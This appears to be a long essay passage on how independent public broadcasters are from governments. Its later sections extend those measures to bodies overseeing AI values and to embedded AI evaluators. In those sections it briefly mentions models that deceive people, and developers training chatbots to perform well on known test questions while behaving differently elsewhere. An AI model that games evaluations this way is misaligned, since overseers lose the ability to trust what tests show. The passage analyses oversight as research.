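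The two-thirds rule also made it harder to appoint a permanent head. RTVE has had rotating, provisional or interim heads for 69 of the 239 months since January 2007, largely because the parties could not agree on anyone. Such heads are badly placed to resist pressure from politicians.

The next test began with the general election of 29 November 2026, in which the PP won 133 seats and the far-right party Vox 52, according to the preliminary results in Xinhua's *Spain's right-wing parties secure majority of lower house seats* (2026). According to PBS News' *Conservative and far-right parties win Spain’s national election, defeating Pedro Sánchez* (2026), Alberto Núñez Feijóo, the PP's leader, was expected to become prime minister if the two parties agreed on a coalition.

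López's term runs until 2030, and Congress can remove RTVE's president only by a two-thirds majority (Maldita.es, *El futuro del presidente de RTVE tras las elecciones del 29N*, 2026). The 2024 decree thus made it easy for Sánchez's allies to appoint a president whom anyone else would still find hard to dismiss. Chauvel wrote that the resulting board consisted of people close to the government and its parliamentary allies.

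The PP and Vox are 49 seats short of two thirds, but they have enough votes to approve a decree-law. El Español's *El PP cesará al presidente de RTVE con un decreto ley exprés* (2026) reported that the PP would use such a decree to remove López, citing RTVE's finances, and to shrink the board. Zárate's *Preguntas y respuestas sobre RTVE tras el cambio de Gobierno* (2026) also reported doubts about the future of several presenters. If López leaves within six months of the new government's arrival, RTVE's VUL will rise to two in three and its score will fall from 0.54 to about 0.46.

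Courts might object again. According to Maldita.es, Spain's Constitutional Court struck down two provisions of the 2018 decree-law, one of them because the government had not justified its urgency. The court ruled in 2021, after Mateo had left.

### Poland

Poland's TVP scored 0.75 in Hanretty's sample. Its main protection was the National Broadcasting Council, which the constitution makes responsible for freedom of speech and the public interest in broadcasting. The council ran competitions to choose TVP's managers.

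The Law and Justice party (PiS) formed a government in November 2015. At the end of December its majority passed an amendment that ended the managers' terms and let the treasury minister appoint their successors. President Andrzej Duda signed it on 7 January 2016, and within days the minister put Jacek Kurski, a former PiS politician, in charge of TVP. That summer a second law gave the power to make these appointments to a new National Media Council, in which PiS held three of the five seats.

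In December 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament had violated the constitution by excluding the Broadcasting Council from the appointments. The PiS government disregarded the ruling and left its new arrangement in place, and Kurski kept his job.

Donald Tusk's coalition, which took office on 13 December 2023, wanted to undo this. But Duda was still president and could veto any new law, and the coalition lacked the three-fifths majority to override him. On 19 December the culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, instead dismissed TVP's management under ordinary company law, which lets an owner replace a company's board. He argued that the 2016 ruling had removed the legal basis for the National Media Council's role. TVP's news channel went off the air the next day.

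When Duda vetoed money for public media, Sienkiewicz put TVP into liquidation. Liquidation is normally used to close a company, but here it gave control to a liquidator appointed by the minister while TVP kept broadcasting.

Whether the government broke the law is still disputed. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish organisation that had long criticised PiS's control of TVP, said the method raised serious legal doubts. A registry court official refused to enter the minister's new managers in the company register, but a court later registered the liquidator. The *2026 Rule of Law report* (Lacourt, 2026) lists Poland among the countries where reform of public media was still under way in July 2026.

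The president's power to veto new laws should make a legal safeguard durable. In 2023 it protected the managers whom PiS had installed, so the new government bypassed the statute. TVP lost its chief after both changes of governing party, only six days after the second.

### Hungary

Hungarian television already had little independence before Fidesz came to power, with a turnover score of only 0.36. Viktor Orbán's government took office in May 2010 with a two-thirds majority in parliament. By the end of the year it had abolished the broadcasting regulator and created a Media Council. Parliament elected the council's five members by a two-thirds vote for nine-year terms. A new fund, MTVA, took over the public broadcasters' staff and property, and the Media Council's chair appointed its head. Close to a thousand employees lost their jobs in 2011.

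Several of these rules would score well on a legal index. Hanretty's index gives a term of more than six years the highest score, 1. But Fidesz had the two-thirds majority needed to choose every member of the council without the opposition, so the long terms protected members whom one party had chosen. When those terms ended in 2019, Fidesz still had enough votes to fill all the seats again.

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a majority of the same size in April 2026. This allowed it to reverse Orbán's rules, according to Reuters' *Hungary's Tisza party submits bill to overhaul public media* (2026). Parliament received the bill on 12 June and passed it on 23 June, according to the International Press Institute's *Hungary* (2026), which welcomed the law as an important first step. The law removed the members of the Media Council, the trustees of the foundation that owned the broadcaster, and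 the executives of the broadcaster and MTVA, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's legal summary. Their terms ended on 27 June, the day after the law was published, as ta3's *Radikálna reforma v Maďarsku prešla* (2026) reported.

An interim leadership took over on 7 July and reportedly dismissed several editors, according to Jutarnji list's *Mađarska državna televizija obustavila informativni program, pogledajte poruku koju su objavili* (2026). The main news channel, M1, showed a black screen with an apology for the untrustworthy information it had broadcast. The Munich Eye's *Hungary Initiates Major Overhaul of Public Media with Broadcast Suspension* reported that the black screen lasted nearly four hours.

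The new structure differs from the one Fidesz built. Insight Hungary's *Hungary passes law dismantling Orban's public media system* (2026) describes a nine-member Independent Public Media Board, with three members nominated by the governing parties, three by the opposition and three by professional media organisations. The companies' leaders must win open competitions. According to Daily News Hungary's *Magyar government changes public media*, a new public media authority also takes ownership of the companies. If the parties' nominees vote along party lines, the other three members will have the deciding votes, so the board's independence will depend heavily on how independent the professional organisations are.

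Fidesz and Tisza each used a two-thirds majority to replace the institution and end existing terms by statute. The two cases look the same in a count of departures, and VUL will count the removal of Orbán's executives as a sign of dependence. *Hungary's initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (Committee to Protect Journalists, 2026) criticised the speed of the law and the lack of meaningful consultation beforehand, though the government has since begun a consultation. M1's coverage of Magyar's government will be better evidence of independence, as will whether the board's members keep their seats after Tisza loses power.

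### Slovakia

Robert Fico's coalition took office in Slovakia on 25 October 2023. Parliament had elected Ľuboš Machaj director general of the public broadcaster, RTVS, in 2022 for a five-year term. In June 2024 the coalition passed a law that abolished RTVS and created a successor, STVR, with the same channels and largely the same staff. The change ended Machaj's term early, on 1 July.

Under the new law, a nine-member council chooses the director general. Parliament elects five members and the culture minister appoints four, so a government with a parliamentary majority can fill every seat. The council chose Martina Flašíková as director general in 2025. The government had also cut the broadcaster's funding by almost a third, from 0.17 to 0.12 per cent of national income.

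The coalition replaced the institution through parliament, as both Hungarian governments did. But Machaj left eight months after the change of government, outside the six-month window, so Slovakia's VUL for this change is 0. The delay had a political cause, as thousands of people demonstrated against the plans, journalists wore black on air in protest, and the government revised its first bill after criticism at home and abroad. A broadcaster with weaker legal protection might have lost its chief in the first week and received a better-justified VUL score.

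### Portugal and the United States

Portugal's 2014 reform is the most encouraging case. Until then, the government chose the board of the public broadcaster, RTP, which had a turnover score of only 0.57. The reform gave that power to an Independent General Council, which also supervises RTP's strategy. The government appoints two of the council's six members, an advisory body representing civil society appoints two, and those four choose the last two.

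The council first used its powers to remove RTP's board. It had rejected the strategy of RTP's president, Alberto da Ponte, and quarrelled with him over a bid for football rights. Gonçalo Reis replaced him in February 2015 and stayed for more than six years, until 2021. Power passed from the centre-right to the Socialists in November 2015 and back to the centre-right in April 2024, but RTP kept its president for at least six months after each change. Measured from Reis's appointment, RTP's VUL for these two changes is 0 and its score is about 0.92.

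That score is based on only one completed tenure, and the board reform came soon after a change in RTP's funding, so the improvement may have more than one cause. The Portuguese rules were no harder to amend than the Spanish ones, yet the Socialists left the council in place when they had an absolute majority from 2022 to 2024. The council may have survived because both large parties find it useful, or because no government has yet wanted to control RTP badly enough to remove it.

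In the United States, politicians withdrew public broadcasting's funding without replacing its chief. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) had two unusual safeguards. No party could hold more than five of the nine seats on its board, and Congress approved its funding two years in advance so that a year's programmes could not affect that year's budget. In April 2025 President Donald Trump tried to dismiss three board members, who went to court. In May he ordered CPB to stop funding the national networks NPR and PBS, which he accused of bias.

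Congress then cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the next two years. The vote was 51 to 48 in the Senate and 216 to 213 in the House of Representatives. CPB began to close in August 2025, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it.

CPB's president, Patricia Harrison, had held the post since 2005, through four changes of US president. That gives a TOR of about 0.05, a VUL of 0 and a score of 0.98. By the turnover measure, CPB would rank as more independent than any of Hanretty's thirty-six broadcasters when politicians closed it down.

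The closure is also relevant to Hanretty's finding that European governments made little use of their control over funding because they could use appointments instead. Where the rules on appointments got in the way, as in Washington, politicians turned to the budget. In a smaller example from Spain, González-Echenique resigned in 2014 amid a dispute with the finance ministry over RTVE's losses. Funding may therefore seem unimportant in ordinary years but be decisive when a government loses patience with a broadcaster. The American case also makes Hanretty's grade for multi-year grants seem too high, because the same majority that grants the money can take it back.

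### Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act

The European Union has tried to put some protections beyond the reach of national majorities. The European Media Freedom Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and national courts must set aside laws that conflict with it. Article 5, on public service media, has applied since 8 August 2025. It places four main duties on governments:

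- They must ensure that public broadcasters are editorially and functionally independent and offer a plurality of information and opinions impartially.
- They must appoint managers through open and transparent procedures, for terms long enough to protect independence. They may dismiss them early only in exceptional cases, on grounds laid down beforehand, and the person concerned must be able to go to court.
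- They must provide adequate, sustainable and predictable funding under criteria laid down in advance.
- They must have an independent body, or another mechanism free from government influence, to monitor all this and publish the results.

These rules are strong on paper, and the second would have applied to most of the removals described here. But the Polish and Slovak removals took place before the rules began to apply in August 2025. The Hungarian law of June 2026 is a difficult first case, because it ended terms early to free a broadcaster from one party's control.

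Many countries were still adjusting their laws a year after the deadline for preparing them. Lacourt's summary of the European Commission's rule of law report, published on 17 July 2026, lists twelve EU countries that were reforming their public media, including Italy, Ireland, France and Portugal. A reform in progress does not prove a breach, and the Commission saw a broadly positive trend, but it was worried about Slovakia, Czechia and Lithuania.

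The report's recommendations are not binding. The Commission can take stronger action by opening an infringement procedure, which starts with a letter and can end in fines from the EU's Court of Justice. In December 2025 it opened one against Hungary over several provisions of the Act. Hungary had already asked the court to annul the whole Act. According to Liberties' *Third Party Observations to the Case C-486/24* (2026), a brief by a network of civil liberties groups, the Hungarian government argued that the EU had used its power to regulate the single market to pursue democracy and the rule of law, which that power does not cover. Liberties replied that government interference distorts competition between media companies, so the two aims cannot be separated. The annulment case was still pending in January 2026.

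If the PP removes López by decree-law, Spain will provide a clearer test than Hungary. Varela (2026), in *Feijóo no podrá ‘tomar’ RTVE hasta finales de 2030*, argued months before the election that European law would be an obstacle even if the PP and Vox won a majority. A government could reply that it was reorganising RTVE and had not singled anyone out for dismissal.

The Court of Justice has rejected similar reasoning about other public bodies. In 2014 it ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early when it set up a new authority. In 2016, in a case about Spain's telecommunications regulator, it ruled that merging a regulator into a larger body did not by itself justify ending its leaders' terms, unless rules existed to protect their independence. Those judgments rested on other EU laws, but Article 5 has a similar purpose. If judges extend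 the Court's reasoning to broadcasters, governments will no longer be able to end a fixed term early so easily by replacing the institution.

Court rulings may arrive too late to help the person dismissed. When the court ruled on the Hungarian commissioner, a successor had been doing the work for more than two years. A government with a four-year term could lose such a case after its own choice of chief had served for most of it.

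### How easily politicians can change the law

One reading of these cases is that a broadcasting law cannot protect a broadcaster from a government with the votes to amend it. In each of the following takeovers, a new government replaced a broadcaster's leadership despite the rules already in place.

| Case | Method | Time from new government to change of leader | Counted by VUL |
|---|---|---|---|
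| Spain, 2018 | Rewrote the rules by decree-law | About eight weeks | Yes |
| Poland, 2015–16 | Rewrote the law | About eight weeks | Yes |
| Poland, 2023 | Went round the law | Six days | Yes |
| Slovakia, 2023–24 | Replaced the institution | Eight months | No |
| Hungary, 2026 | Replaced the institution | About seven weeks | Yes |

Legal indexes don't capture this weakness because they score the content of the rules but not who can change them. A question about amendment would be easy to add. A law could score 0 if the government can change it by decree, 0.5 if changing it takes an ordinary act of parliament, and 1 if it takes the opposition's consent.

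Rules that are hard to amend do not always indicate independence, because they preserve whatever arrangement exists when they come into force. Parts of Hungary's media law required a two-thirds majority to amend, so an index that rewarded this would have rated Fidesz's control as excellent protection. In Poland, the president's veto made the law hard to change and kept PiS's appointees in place. An index would also need to grade how the first board was appointed.

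The other reading is that law makes interference harder and more visible. Under the 1980 statute, a Spanish government could replace RTVE's chief by sending a fax. Since 2006, it has needed a published decree, a vote in Congress and a justification that judges can examine. Fico's coalition needed eight months and a new institution to remove Machaj, which gave its opponents time to organise. These steps also leave dated public records, which are much easier for researchers to study than a telephone call.

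The evidence for this reading is weaker where it matters most. RTVE's presidents have not stayed longer since 2006, and several resigned before their terms ended, which a determined government can bring about without issuing a decree. The added difficulty of interfering delayed the Slovak government but did not stop it. It probably matters more to governments that would like a friendlier broadcaster but not a public fight over it. Portugal may be such a case, but a government that was deterred from interfering is hard to distinguish from one that never wanted to.

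The two readings are compatible if a law protects a broadcaster well between reforms but poorly against a new majority determined to change it. Hanretty's estimate of 0.411 measures the effect of a law while it lasts, because a broadcaster counts as a separate case in the data under each substantially different law. RTVE's 2006 rules on appointments lasted less than six years before the first decree changed them, so a forecast of a reform's effect also depends on how long the reform will survive.

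## Signs that a body setting AI values is independent

The companies that make chatbots train them to follow certain values, which affect, for example, when they refuse a request or how even-handed they are about a candidate for office. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, choose these values themselves and publish long documents describing them. An AI value authority would be a public or private body with power to decide or review the values developers build into their systems. Researchers could judge its independence with the methods they use on broadcasters, but they would have to adapt those methods.

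### The bodies that come closest

None of today's candidates is a public authority over AI values. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has considerable formal power, but only over one company. Its five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years. According to The Information, a technology news outlet, they can now elect a majority of the seven-member board. The board must also give them advance notice of certain major actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). But the trustees do not write Claude's values, and Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

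Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created its Oversight Board in 2020 to rule on its decisions to remove or keep particular posts. The Board's charter makes these rulings binding unless carrying them out would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to but may reject. Because the Board reviews what people post, it deals with AI mainly when a post contains AI-generated material.

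Britain founded a government institute for testing AI in late 2023, and the United States followed within months. Both began by testing models that companies agreed to share, and had no power to stop a release. In February 2025 ministers renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, the topics closest to a chatbot's values. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

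The newest candidates are outside evaluators who work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, was getting access like an employee's. A month later, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators mostly check whether models behave as the company intends, for example whether a model deceives people, and they have no power to decide what behaviour the company should aim for.

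### Governments on one side, companies on the other

Hanretty set commercial pressure aside, but a body that sets AI values would have to be independent of AI companies as well as governments. A government would care what chatbots tell millions of citizens about its record, and a company would prefer values that do not delay its releases or annoy its customers.

A body's independence from government may depend on help from AI companies. No government chooses METR's staff, but METR needs the companies' cooperation for most of its work. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen METR assessments between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the company concerned. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies have given it access and tokens, the units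 of text for which they normally charge.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and noted that auditors of company accounts would have to withdraw over some relationships of this kind.

A government institute has the opposite problem. It answers to a minister, but it does not have to rely on a company's goodwill if the law lets it demand access. Maggetti found that regulators close to the firms they supervise were more independent of politicians, which suggests that this trade-off is common.

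The same small group of experts also moves between these bodies. Paul Christiano, one of the Trust's first trustees, left in April 2024 to lead AI safety work at the American institute. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later took a job at Anthropic. An official who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to offend it, though neither move is evidence of improper influence.

Researchers should score an authority's independence from governments and from companies separately, and judge it by the lower score. If they averaged the two, an authority that scored 0.9 for independence from governments and 0.1 for independence from companies would get 0.5, the same as one that scored 0.5 on both. Gran and Patterson's rule of the weakest guarantee suits this case because either a government or a company could capture the authority on its own.

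### Scoring the rules twice

Hanretty's questions about terms, appointments and dismissals would also apply to a body that sets AI values, with separate answers for governments and for companies. The Trust would score very well on independence from governments, since no government has a role in choosing trustees.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would get mixed grades for independence from the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and the existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined. Hanretty gave appointment by an independent body the top grade, but the consultation should probably lower the Trust's grade. Trustees serve terms of only one year, which would score near the bottom of any index of this kind. A short term matters less when colleagues decide on renewal than when a minister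 does, though a company that dislikes a trustee can still say so.

Who can change the rules may matter most, and Hanretty's index has no question about it. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and included "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power. The effect of these provisions depends on who holds the votes. The Information reported that Anthropic was preparing to give its founders shares with extra votes, which could protect them from outside shareholders. If those votes also count towards the supermajority, the Trust's safety may depend on the founders' support.

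Assessing the independence of evaluators would also require asking who decides what they may see and who decides what they may publish. These questions barely arise for a broadcaster, which gathers its own news and transmits it without needing anyone's permission.

### Heads who leave, and when

Hanretty's turnover measures are easy to apply to CAISI. Kelly became director in February 2024 and left in early February 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump took office. Her tenure lasted one year, so TOR is 1. The only change of government in that time led to her departure, so VUL is also 1. The score is 1 − (1 + 1)/2 = 0, below Bulgarian television's 0.27.

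One tenure is a tiny sample, and a new administration normally replaces officials in posts like this one. The zero still shows that the government treats the post as its own to fill, though not that anyone distorted the institute's tests. A full count would include every later head. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* named Chris Fall as the reported choice for the next director.

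For companies, the equivalent of a change of government is a clash with the authority, such as a ruling that the company publicly resists. Researchers would count how often the head of the authority left within six months of a clash. OpenAI had a clash in November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled it dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as the board's rules allowed. Most employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites OpenAI as a warning against assuming that formal powers match real ones.

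Counting departures alone would give a misleading picture of Anthropic's Trust. Two of its five original trustees, Christiano and Jason Matheny, left within about seven months, a very high turnover rate. Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND, stepped down to avoid conflicts with its policy work. Avoiding a conflict of interest protects independence, yet his departure would count against the Trust. Later trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it described the Trust as a check on the company.

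### Money, computers and permission

Researchers studying a broadcaster would look for a budget cut after an unwelcome programme. An AI evaluator could also lose access to a model, which could be worse than losing money. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company has admitted that pooled or government funding would be better. Researchers could check whether the contract continues after a critical report.

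OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce involves no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit can ask for more access during its six weeks on site, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Such a list would be one of the best sources for a scorecard, because the refusals would otherwise go unrecorded.

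A company can also end an evaluator's independence by buying it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. A scorecard that only tracked cuts would miss an offer like this.

### Obeyed, refused or bypassed

The Oversight Board has the longest record of any of these bodies. The Board reports that Meta has fully or partly implemented, or made progress on, about three quarters of the more than 300 recommendations it has issued since 2021.

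That figure combines easy requests with hard ones. In 2023 the Board ruled on a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened political opponents with violence. It ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, as the charter required, but refused to suspend the accounts. The percentage gives that recommendation the same weight as a request to clarify a sentence in the rules. Meta also has a category for recommendations that describe work it already does, and a board that made only recommendations of that kind would have an excellent record without influencing the company.

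A better measure would include only decisions that the company or government had opposed beforehand, and record whether it obeyed, formally overruled or ignored each one.

An assessment should also record important decisions that never reached the body. In January 2025, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first asking its Oversight Board for an opinion. The Board later criticised Meta for making the changes hastily. These were probably the most important decisions about Meta's content rules that year, but they would not lower the percentage of the Board's recommendations that Meta implemented. The timing also shows why pressure from the company and pressure from the government can be hard to separate, since a company may change its rules to please a new government.

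### What evaluators may publish

Publication terms for AI evaluators came into dispute in autumn 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies also choose who reviews them.

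The eventual terms differ. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. Anthropic can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The table compares this arrangement with Transluce's and with the one that both Mowshowitz and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe.

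| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Within an agreed scope |
| Staff | Six | OpenAI approves each person | Six, for four months |
| What the evaluator cannot publish | Non-public information that Anthropic redacts | Non-public information that OpenAI redacts, and any results on internal-only models | Confidential information that OpenAI redacts, and employees' statements without confirmation from OpenAI or independent proof |
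| What it can disclose about the limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | Refused requests, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions | Refused confirmations, and how redactions affected its conclusions |

Newer evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves their reports, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A short delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that criminals could exploit, but researchers should record how many days it lasts, since a delay can also keep bad news from coming out until after a product launch.

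Altman pledged in September to give evaluators access like an employee's. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agreed but welcomed the choice of evaluators, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit any.

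METR's publications allow a rough comparison over time. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR staff read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of a risk report. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was far more restricted, because although METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

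The redactions may not mean a sharp loss of independence, though they look like one. Anthropic said it made them because METR was studying how much AI speeds up the company's own research, and the best evidence about that is also what a competitor would most like to know. Better access may also have let METR see more material that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. A count of redactions is therefore meaningful only alongside a description of what the evaluator saw. METR's table of the evidence it could and could not discuss helps to provide that description.

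### Changes in a chatbot's answers

A change in an AI system's answers is the most direct sign that outside pressure has changed its values. In July 2025, for example, a user asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and Grok answered that it was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates.

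The New York Times tested this more systematically by putting 41 political questions to different versions of Grok. Between May and July, xAI's changes moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. No independent body stood between Musk and Grok's instructions, so these results show roughly what to expect when an owner is free to intervene, including that the owner does not always get the intended result.

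To test an authority, researchers would put a fixed set of questions to the same chatbots every month and record the dates of political or commercial pressure, such as July 2025, when Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral AI models. Companies release new models every few months, so some answers will change anyway. As in the comparison with other television channels, researchers could therefore include chatbots whose makers do not sell to the government, and questions on which the government has no opinion. A change that appears only in government suppliers' chatbots, and only on sensitive questions, would be suspicious. If the authority had published a decision calling for that change, however, the researchers would have to study how it reached the decision.

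### Five years of an invented authority

Suppose Ruritania, the fictional country whose broadcaster illustrated Hanretty's index, sets up an AI Values Council. The Council issues binding rules on what chatbots may do, and its chair serves for six years. One company, Halden, makes most of the country's chatbots. After five years, researchers publish the following scorecard, in which 1 is the most independent.

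| Sign | Towards the government | Towards Halden |
|---|---|---|
| Chair still in office six months after a change of government or a public clash with Halden | 0 of 1 (0.00) | 2 of 2 (1.00) |
| Unwelcome decisions not followed within a year by a cut in money or access | 2 of 3 (0.67) | 3 of 4 (0.75) |
| Decisions obeyed despite opposition | 4 of 5 (0.80) | 6 of 10 (0.60) |
| Reports published without undue delay or important redactions | 9 of 10 (0.90) | 6 of 10 (0.60) |
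| Cases of pressure not followed by an unexplained change in chatbots' answers | 3 of 4 (0.75) | 2 of 4 (0.50) |
| **Average of the five signs** | **0.62** | **0.69** |
| Legal protection, scored separately | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The legal scores stay out of the average so that researchers can still ask whether the law predicts practice.

The chair's departure is ambiguous. A new government took office in the third year, and the chair resigned five months later. But the chair had clashed with Halden over a rule on advertising to children four months before resigning, and joined the company the following year. The resignation counts against the government in the scorecard. If the researchers instead decided that Halden had lured the chair away, the government's average would rise to 0.82 and Halden's would fall to 0.59. If they treated the move as an ordinary change of job, the government's average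 would also be 0.82, and Halden's would be 0.69.

The Council is judged by its lower score, which is 0.62 if the government was responsible and 0.59 if Halden was. These scores are almost the same, but Ruritania might need to protect the chair from ministers in the first case and ban chairs from joining AI companies for several years in the second. Dates cannot show who was responsible, so the researchers would have to find out when the chair first discussed a job with Halden, whether a minister had asked for the resignation, and whether the successor was closer to the government or to the company.

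Ruritania had only one change of government in five years, so a single event moved the government's average by 0.20. Publishing the counts beside the decimals at least lets readers see when a decimal is based on little evidence.

### Short histories and staged scores

Real authorities would have the same problem. Hanretty's records often went back decades, but the Trust dates from 2023 and METR's team moved into Anthropic only in October 2026. There is also no baseline for what share of a healthy authority's opposed decisions would be obeyed, so Ruritania's 0.60 could be good or bad.

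A practical start would be to compare the same evaluator's experience at different companies. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if its assessments were similar in scope, differences in refusals and redactions would reflect the companies more than METR's habits. One measure under discussion in the negotiations that Reuters described would stop evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but no single evaluator could then compare the two companies firsthand.

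Once people care about a scorecard, governments and companies will try to look good on it. If the scorecard counted only decisions that a company had opposed, the company could improve its record by protesting loudly against minor decisions and then obeying them. An authority could try to look tough by picking fights over minor matters. To prevent this, a separate panel could grade the importance of each decision before anyone knew the outcome.

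Developers can improve the score less visibly by restricting access, since nobody has to redact a document that the evaluator never sees. A count of redactions in Transluce's report would miss OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models, because the ban applies before any dispute over wording begins. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings and can act on them, but the public cannot. Developers could also train a chatbot to do well on known questions while it behaved differently elsewhere, so researchers would need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

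A lack of conflict is harder to interpret because, as with broadcasters, a chair whom everyone leaves alone may be independent or obedient. If an authority has never made an unwelcome decision, there would be nothing to count in most rows of the scorecard, and researchers should mark those rows "untested", not 1. By that standard, much of the Trust's record would be untested, since the public evidence of its power consists mostly of appointments, such as that of Jay Kreps, a software executive, to Anthropic's board.

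Even if a body is untested, its minutes and draft decisions might show whether members dropped a ruling they were considering after hearing from a minister or a company. Former members could also describe such episodes, if their contracts allowed it. Publishing drafts and letting former members speak freely would suggest independence, since an obedient body would probably avoid that risk.

### Answering to elected governments

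Some people would object to keeping such a body independent of governments. Central banks are the classic case for independence, but most people agree on their goal of low inflation, which politicians are tempted to neglect before an election. There is no similar agreement about what a chatbot should tell a teenager about abortion. On this view, choosing between such values is politics, and voters should be able to remove whoever does it. The argument is stronger because company executives now make these choices, and voters cannot remove them. Gyges compared METR unfavourably with the government supervisors who work inside banks and have legal authority.

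A government has its own interest in how chatbots answer, because people ask them about ministers, taxes and wars. If it controls the chatbots' values, it can influence what voters learn about its performance. Voters cannot easily correct this at the next election, since the chatbots may have shaped what they know. Democracies face the same problem with public broadcasting, where parliament usually sets the broadcaster's purposes in law and leaves it to decide what to report.

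This reply is convincing about applying values but less so about choosing them. If an unelected council decided on its own what chatbots should teach children about religion, many citizens would reasonably ask who had given it that right. It is probably best for parliament to debate and pass the general principles in public, and for the authority to apply them to particular companies and cases without instructions.

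The scorecard would then have to separate democratic control from interference. If parliament overruled the authority through a general law, after open debate, researchers should record this but not lower the score. A private call from a minister should count against independence even if the minister wanted something popular. A government with a majority can also interfere by passing a law, as Slovakia's did, so a law that reverses a single ruling or ends one chair's term should count as interference, however large the majority that passed it.
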